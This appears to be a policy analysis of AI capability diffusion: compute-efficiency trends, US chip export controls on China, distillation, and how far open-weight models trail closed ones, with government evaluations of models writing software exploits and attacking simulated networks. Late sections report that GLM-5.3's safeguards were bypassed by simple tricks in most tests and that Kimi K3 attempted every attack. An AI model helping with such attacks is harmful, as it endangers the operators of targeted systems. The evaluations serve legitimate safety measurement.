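The leader's continuing advantage is only partly reassuring to someone worried about misuse. A model that can help an attacker break into a hospital's computers can still do so after a better model exists. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between the leader's discovery of a capability and its wide availability a "critical period", much like Toner's adaptation buffer. During that period, a leading laboratory could use its stronger model to find and fix software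 flaws. This may work less well in biology, because even a much better model might not find a cure for what a weaker one helped someone make.

The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same improvements in methods, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Its creators say that growing budgets and secrecy about methods both lengthen the lag. Secrecy has increased. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4. Releasing weights can shorten the lag by more than these two factors lengthen it. Someone with $1,000 who would have waited 8.3 years to train a GPT-4 could download an equally capable model after sixteen months, though they would have had to rent a machine to run it.

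### How fast the compute requirement falls

The halving time in such a calculation is very uncertain, mainly because of the part that comes from better methods and data. Estimates for language models range widely, and most have been rising. The first row of the table reflects two analyses that METR cites, and the other rows use figures compiled in an essay from Epoch AI's newsletter.

| What the estimate measures | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time |
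|---|---|---|
| Matching GPT-2, since 2019 | 1.6 to 1.7-fold | 16–18 months |
| Changes in model design, for very large training runs | 2.2-fold | 10 months |
| Initial training only (2024) | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| Mostly initial training (2025) | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Successive models at the same test score (2025) | 16-fold | 3 months |

The statistical ranges are even wider. The threefold estimate could be anything from 1.5 to 64, and the sixfold one from 2 to 50.

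The GPT-2 figure fits the fall in the model's price well. If compute needs fall 1.65-fold a year and hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years, the cost should fall about 2.3-fold a year. Karpathy's figure is 2.5-fold.

Researchers get the larger numbers in two main ways. Some choose a test score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a trend line to them. With few models, the line can be absurdly steep. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute, which would imply a 244-million-fold improvement per year. Others fit a statistical model to many systems. One such study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that this assumption might make its estimate of the growth rate up to nine times too high. Both approaches are also less reliable because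 companies often keep their training compute secret.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. *Catch-up* progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level already achieved. *Frontier* progress is the improvement that better methods would bring to the leader's next model if its compute stayed the same. Catching up probably takes fewer resources, because a follower knows that the goal is achievable, can use published methods, and can sometimes train on the first model's outputs. The leader also has to run the experiments that fail. METR's finding that imported ideas contributed most to the speedrun supports this view, though METR warns that its record contains only the ideas that worked.

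The highest estimates, around 60-fold a year, are for catch-up. They depend only a little on starting models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, which critics suspected had inflated them because these models used an unusual amount of compute for their ability and so were easy to match with less. Without those models, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. A stronger objection is that developers increasingly tune models to the tests, which makes followers look better than they are. Another is that many newer models reason at length before answering, which saves compute in training but uses more on each answer, so even a model that was cheap to create can be expensive for an individual to run.

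Researchers also disagree about whether small developers benefit as much as large ones. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested several well-known improvements on a small version of GPT-2. Those that worked at that size together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The team credits the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with savings of 10 to 50 times or more at large scale. If most progress brings larger savings at large scale, large developers gain more from each advance and are also more likely to discover it. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that laboratories can predict large-scale results from small experiments. Josephson replies that what a leading laboratory calls a small experiment may use hundreds of H100s, far more than most outsiders can afford. The tests used only one small model, so they cannot resolve the disagreement,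 but they may help explain why the compute needed for a GPT-2 has fallen more slowly than estimates suggest it has for larger models.

Better data probably matters as much as better design. A tenfold improvement every year would make DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, nearly a million times more efficient, but the two designs are not that different. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, a personal opinion piece, attributes much of the gain to cleaner and partly machine-written training text. As a small example, Karpathy's project switched to a different collection of training text in March 2026, and the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

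The same author's best guess, a tenfold fall each year, is reasonable for catching up with recent models, but anyone planning around it should also try the slower and faster estimates. If improvements in methods and data alone cut the compute needed threefold a year, someone with $1,000 would wait about ten and a half years to train a model that costs $100 million today, or about four years if the cut were sixteenfold.

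## 2022–2026: Chip export controls, distillation and China's distance from the frontier

A developer with less compute usually takes longer to match a leading model. Since October 2022 the American government has tried to slow China down by limiting the chips it can buy. In the autumn of 2026, two estimates put China's AI compute at a seventh and a ninth of America's, yet its best models were only months behind America's. The limits have clearly reduced how many people Chinese companies can serve. They have probably also lengthened America's lead in model quality, but by less than the gap in compute would suggest.

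### Four years of chip rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules. It rates chips by *total processing performance*, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. TPP measures theoretical speed, as the old rating for supercomputers did. The table lists the main steps and draws partly on BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

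| Date | What the government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required a licence to send China advanced chip-making machines, and chips that were both fast and quick to exchange data with other chips |
| October 2023 | Extended this to any AI chip rated at 4,800 TPP or more, and to some weaker ones |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more chip-making tools |
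| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them again three months later |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in data centres abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and for chips going to five more countries |

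Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit each limit. After the 2022 rule, it sold China the H800, which calculated about as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed. When the 2023 rule covered the H800 too, Nvidia offered the H20, which had about 15 percent of the H100's TPP but faster memory. The low TPP made the H20 poor for training, but it was still good for serving users, because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each word of an answer. The US government's 2025 reversal on the H20, described in Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, therefore mattered more to Chinese companies than the chip's TPP suggests.

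In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP, more than four times the 2023 limit. Exporters had to show that American customers would not face delays and that China would get no more than half as many of each chip as the United States. An American laboratory had to test the shipments. By May the government had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list them as "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show how many arrived.

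Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, because the rules covered selling chips but not using them remotely. The new limit is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800), and applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. The five added countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS feared that buyers would pass chips on to China. Qualifying companies with American headquarters can still get chips there without a licence, but the supplier must report the transaction.

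As of early December 2026, a Chinese company could therefore apply to buy an H200 with some hope of success, but could expect to be refused anything better. It needed a licence to rent more than a few hundred top chips at a single site anywhere in the world. Its foreign subsidiaries also needed licences to buy chips, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May. The November rule also deleted most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting model weights.

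### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

Some buyers had stocked up before the first rule. High-Flyer, the investment fund that founded DeepSeek, already owned about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Other buyers had time to stock up afterward because the H800 stayed legal for a year.

Others bought chips illegally. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports that John Moolenaar, a House committee chairman, called a $2.5 billion smuggling case announced by the Justice Department potentially the largest export-control violation in American history. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026)). Huawei's flagship AI data centre, one of China's largest, draws about 170 megawatts, roughly a ninth as much, and its chips do less computing per watt.

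Renting foreign compute was legal and may have been just as important. In October 2026, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, citing the South China Morning Post, put the foreign compute that Chinese companies used remotely at the equivalent of about a million H100s. It forecast a rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came before the November rule. Since then SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled. It expects Chinese laboratories to move training back to China and use data centres abroad to run the finished models.

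### Huawei's chips and the size of the gap

The last option was to buy Chinese chips. Huawei designs the country's leading AI chips, and its site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives some idea of how much computing power they provide. To measure the site for *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought satellite photographs and examined the cooling equipment on the roofs. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the size and number of the coolers show roughly how much power the chips inside can use. Cottier and Bye left out one group of buildings with too few coolers for AI. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips it would have installed as each building opened.

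The researchers estimated that Horinger had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the site had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which is unrelated to the codebreaking machine, has about 14 times as much computing power. Even the top of Horinger's range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2. Horinger is only one site, but the researchers searched widely and found only two others in China likely to match or slightly exceed it.

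Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and that Nvidia will make about 6 million, each with roughly seven times the performance of a Huawei chip. Nvidia would therefore produce about 25 times as much compute. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't fit as many transistors on a chip as Nvidia's manufacturer can, because the Dutch government stopped it from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

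On these figures, Chinese companies rented more compute abroad in 2026 than Huawei will make all year. The 879,000 approved chips would also provide more compute than Huawei's output if most were H200s and all arrived. Washington's decisions on rentals and licences can therefore change China's supply faster than its own factories can. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that a larger sale, of three million H200s, would give China more compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

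Chinese chips are also harder to use. Developers write AI programs with Nvidia's CUDA software, which has had years of testing. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese equivalents as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

### What Chinese developers say

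In 2024 Liang Wenfeng complained that chip bans were DeepSeek's real problem, and many similar complaints followed. Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI, has said "the gap is actually widening". In November 2026 Tencent announced that its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly for a year and not regain its earlier pace until 2028. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) quotes an analyst who blamed the American limits. Companies have little reason to exaggerate bad news about their own products, so these announcements are better evidence than complaints aimed at Washington.

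Chinese developers also have less money to spend than their American rivals. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Export controls can't explain all of that difference, because neither company could have afforded as much compute as Anthropic even if Nvidia had been free to sell them the chips.

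### DeepSeek and Kimi

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. It reported that the final training run used 2,048 H800s, took under two months and would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. That figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, so the widespread claim that DeepSeek had built a leading model for $6 million was wrong. The run was still remarkably small. On many tests, V3 did about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

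Several of DeepSeek's methods helped it work around shortages of computing power, memory and bandwidth between chips. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each word, which cuts the calculation by a factor of about 18. A technique called multi-head latent attention compresses the data a model stores about the text so far, so it needs less memory. DeepSeek's engineers also rearranged the work so that the H800s could calculate while they waited for data from one another, which made up for some of the speed that Nvidia had removed from the links between them.

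R1, a *reasoning model*, followed in January 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had shown the first one, o1, four months earlier. To train R1, DeepSeek had it attempt each problem several times, checked the answers automatically and strengthened whatever had led to the better attempts. R1 matched o1 on competition mathematics. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much compute as training o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

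In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to publish the weights within about ten days. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and below only those companies' newest models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that a lag of six to eight months had shrunk to "a matter of weeks".

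This was too generous to K3, which had not matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a model already more than five weeks old. "Weeks" was therefore the minimum lag. In November 2026, the writer Dan Wang still put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. He also estimated that the United States had about seven times China's compute, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one.

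### Why a tenth of the compute can mean a delay of months

Suppose two developers have equally good methods, and one has a tenth of the other's compute. The poorer one can match the richer one's model once better methods have cut the compute needed to a tenth. This is the earlier formula for falling cost, with compute in place of money:

lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute needed)

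The lag grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so a hundredfold gap produces only twice the lag of a tenfold gap. The yearly fall in the compute needed is the rate of progress in methods and data, which is very uncertain, so the table uses three of the published estimates. The last column also assumes that copying from the leader's models cuts the compute the follower needs to a third.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Lag if copying also saves two-thirds |
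|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 13 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 6 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 5 months |

The middle row is close to the lag Wang and others report. The formula also holds the follower's compute fixed. If that compute tripled every year, the 12 months would fall to 8.

A developer also does not need ten times the total compute to train a model that uses ten times the training compute. Laboratories use most of their compute for experiments and need more to serve customers. A laboratory with few chips can devote a larger share of them to training a single model and accept fewer users, so the gap in training compute between the best Chinese and American models can be smaller than the gap in total compute between the two countries.

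### Published methods and distillation

According to Epoch AI's essay, a developer can make up for having less compute in three ways: inventing better methods, copying other people's methods, and learning from other people's models. Each helps a follower catch up only if the leader gains less from it, because a tenfold gap remains tenfold if both gain equally.

The essay argues that developers with few chips are probably not the better inventors. Scarcity pushes them to use compute efficiently, as DeepSeek did. But testing ideas takes compute, some ideas save more of it at large scale, and the richest laboratories pay much higher salaries. OpenAI and Google produced most of the big advances, including reasoning models.

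Copying methods is usually faster than inventing them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a follower that learned a method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep working during those months. Leaders can also copy followers. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American laboratories can use them on ten times as many chips.

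That leaves distillation, in which a weaker model learns to reason from a stronger model's worked answers instead of by trial and error. DeepSeek demonstrated the effect by distilling R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. One with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored only 28.9 percent. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science exam, it scored 33.8 percent, not much better than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

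The training text for this was about 4 billion *tokens*, the words and word fragments that models process. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI's essay suggests that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many.

The essay tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably not ten. Some of its evidence gives only an upper limit on the saving. Olmo 3, an American open model, did better than others of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only part of its training. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the tests their makers had in mind, especially at recalling facts. The leader can keep its best model to itself, and reasoning on new kinds of task still takes a lot of training by trial and error, which the follower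 has to pay for.

### The accusation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones.

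Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had closed the gap, but two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The second view fits the evidence better. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from its customers, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it to make R1. DeepSeek also published a training method that others could try. Most of V3's savings came from its design, which nobody can learn from a model's answers. But a threefold saving from distillation would have been worth about six months in the middle row of the table, as much as the rest of the lag. The agencies were right to treat distillation as important,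 even if the official overstated its role.

American laboratories have a commercial interest in this argument. Anthropic, for example, wants the government to both tighten chip controls and disrupt distillation. In November 2026 Chinese companies faced both measures at once, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the targeted tactics as ones they had long relied on. If China's lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

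### Did the controls lengthen the lead?

China's lag did not grow after the controls began. Tsinghua University's GLM-130B, which its makers found better than GPT-3 on many English tests, came out in August 2022, 27 months after GPT-3 and two months before the first rule. DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after OpenAI's o1. But few Chinese companies had wanted a large language model before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and after that they all did. Stockpiles, H800s and rented chips also weakened the effect of the early rules. Epoch AI guesses in an essay that the gap in compute has stayed about the same, and that this is why the gap in ability has too. The controls may have stopped the lag from shrinking further, but a before-and-after comparison can't show whether they did.

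American developers of open-weight models may buy any chip they can pay for, but they are not ahead of their Chinese competitors, so chips do not decide everything. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, counts at least five Chinese laboratories whose open models equal or surpass the best American one. When Amazon released the weights of a new model, Ergo, in December 2026, Moonshot's latest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was ahead of it on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI. This shows that Chinese developers have the skill to use limited chips well. It is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks, because the American companies with the most compute keep their best models closed, and the Americans would have won the comparison easily if those models had been published.

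The controls may have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their models. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that a company without enough chips to serve its users gains more from giving its model away, because other firms then run it on their own chips. He doesn't think this is the whole explanation, and Meta published its models without any such shortage. But if he is right, controls meant to delay a rival have helped frontier capabilities reach open-weight models sooner.

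The effect is clearest in the number of people that Chinese companies can serve. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it announced K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, and DeepSeek had restricted access to its service after R1. Sudden success can overwhelm any company, so these two cases are weak evidence by themselves, but they are consistent with Alibaba's forecast of slower cloud growth and with a national gap of seven to nine times. More efficient methods can reduce the computing needed to serve each user but can't eliminate it.

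The formula gives a rough estimate of the delay if we assume that Chinese developers would have had a third as much compute as the Americans without the controls, instead of a tenth. If the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold a year, they would have been about six months closer. The real effect is probably smaller, because a follower that has nearly caught up has less to copy. The controls may therefore have added several months to the American lead in quality, though nobody can check these assumptions. They have also kept Chinese companies from serving a large share of the users they could otherwise have served.

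Those months could become more valuable. Laboratories increasingly use their own models to do research, and Parrack argues that extra compute then works like extra researchers, so a country with nine times as much compute would pull further ahead. Experts told AFP that the controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips (*US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs*, 2026). If Somala and Bye are right about Huawei, that effort will not close the gap before 2030.

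## 2023–2026: How far downloadable models trail the best closed ones

Chinese laboratories publish the weights of many of their best models, so America's lead over China is roughly the delay before anyone can download a model as good as the best American ones. Most estimates from 2026 put that delay at two to seven months, though a comparison using private tests found eight to ten. In April 2026, the hacking skill of two models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, prompted international warnings. By the end of August, an open-weight model nearly matched Mythos Preview, though few people could run it at home.

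### Looking back from a score

Researchers usually measure the lag as the time between an open-weight model's release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published on 4 November 2026, scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier.

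The lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model is released, then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and it was 93 days behind.

Counting forward from a particular closed model to the first open-weight model that matches it can give a much longer lag. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the best closed model when Meta released it in July 2024. It was also the first open-weight model to clearly match the original GPT-4, which was by then 16 months old. Both figures are correct, because Llama 3.1 went well past GPT-4 and came close to much newer models. Someone preparing for a specific danger needs the forward count, since the danger begins when an open-weight model can do what the closed model could.

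The scores are also uncertain. In May 2026 data, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, with a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range runs from below the score of GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, to above that of GPT-5.5 (158.2), which OpenAI released three days after K2.6. K2.6's range alone means its lag could be more than eight months or zero, so an average over several models is safer than a figure for one.

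### The estimates

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test how well models can hack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks, some suited to a technically minded beginner and others to an expert with over ten years' experience. AISI also has models attack simulated company networks from start to finish. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares one Chinese model, made by Zhipu AI (called Z.ai outside China), with American ones in hacking, software, science and mathematics.

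Two other sources help show how much the choice of test matters. *How far behind are open models* compares results on nine public and eight private tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises the group's estimates, including those from a hacking index and a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled.

| Published | Source | Test | Lag to open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
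| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months for the best model |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking only | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
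| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General index | 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 175 for Amazon's Ergo |
| Undated | *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Undated | *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI thinks it is, because the lag was 6 to 10 months in its earlier, unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025. But Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months to four. Raschka's figures rose from 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek's R1, then fell to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI also cites an older estimate of 5 to 22 months, so the longest lags have probably become rarer.

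The lag also depends on which country's models a person is willing to use. In December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Ergo, trailed the best closed models by about three months more than the best Chinese open-weight model did.

### Kimi K3's hacking test

In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the British and American institutes tested the model together. They used ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can write *exploits*, programs that attack software through a flaw in it. EternalBlue, for example, was an exploit for Windows. The test covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw. It earns credit for each stage of an attack it completes, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code.

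Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, the most serious kind of attack, while the American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

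A model can score less than half what the leaders do and still be only a few months behind, if the leaders have improved quickly. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and measured Mythos Preview, from April, at 57.2 percent on ExploitBench. If Opus 4.6 would have scored about the same as GLM-5.2 on that test, Kimi K3's 32.2 percent falls between the best closed scores of February and April. That puts Kimi K3 roughly three to six months behind, in line with the other estimates, and the gap in scores was wide because closed models improved so much in those months.

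The test may also overstate the practical difference. The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Someone with bad intentions might therefore have got more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refused.

An attacker can also try again. If Kimi K3 succeeds one time in ten and each attempt is independent, 22 attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. That rate is uncertain because it comes from only one success in ten attempts, and a real company might notice the failures, whereas the simulated network had no defenders. But repeated attempts can be cheap. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's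 V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far as the others.

### Why the estimates differ

Public tests probably favour open-weight models, because developers can tune a model to them and the questions may end up in its training text. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both public and private tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (public) | 98.6% | 99.5% |
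| Fixing faults in well-known software (public) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7% | 80.1% |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on the private test CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Tuning explains only part of the discrepancy, because the private test is also harder. Both models also scored close to full marks in mathematics, which left little room for a difference.

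Lags also tend to be longer on longer tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks but almost seven on the simulated networks. A small difference in reliability becomes a big one over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 32 steps in a row 72 percent of the time, while a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time does so only 19 percent of the time. AISI has fewer networks than short tasks and gives the network results less weight. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan.

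The subject tested affects the measured lag less consistently. Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. AISI may also have slightly overestimated the lag of open-weight models because it did not try special techniques to get the most out of them.

These estimates also leave out any months when a laboratory has a model but hasn't announced it. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as DeepMind did with Gopher. Those extra months don't help outsiders unless the laboratory warns them.

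Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use. That leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations.

### When open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. The company announced the model in April 2026 and limited access through Project Glasswing so trusted defenders could fix important software first.

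OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also a closed model, caught up with Mythos Preview within the same month. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4 percent of AISI's hardest short tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. The difference is too small to say which was better.

Adding the published lags to April 2026 gives a set of simple forecasts for when an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview.

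| Lag used | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, 4 months | August 2026 |
| AISI's hacking tests of 2026, 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| AISI's hacking tests of 2025, 6 to 10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| Private tests, 8 to 10 months | December 2026 to February 2027 |

AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would improve as suddenly as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had already closed the gap. But they still trailed in exploit writing. In July, CAISI gave GLM-5.2, then probably the best open-weight model, a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, well under half of Mythos Preview's score.

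Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

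*GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench by Z.ai's own figures, close to the 57.2 percent that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The scores come from different testers, whose methods can shift a result by a few points. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 21.4 percent in CAISI's test and 24.4 percent in the joint test. GLM-5.3 also scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 83.8.

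Other testers broadly confirmed the improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, reports that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In its simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic has a commercial reason to call a free competitor dangerous, but not to say that it has nearly caught up. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) likewise describes the result as close to Mythos Preview, not equal to it.

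Epoch AI's hacking index is harder to interpret because the lag can be counted from two dates. In October, the index put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If the lag is counted from mid-October, those closed models date from mid-March to mid-April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. If it is counted from August, when GLM-5.3's weights were released, they date from late January to late February, before Mythos Preview.

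GLM-5.3 did less well on long attacks. In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

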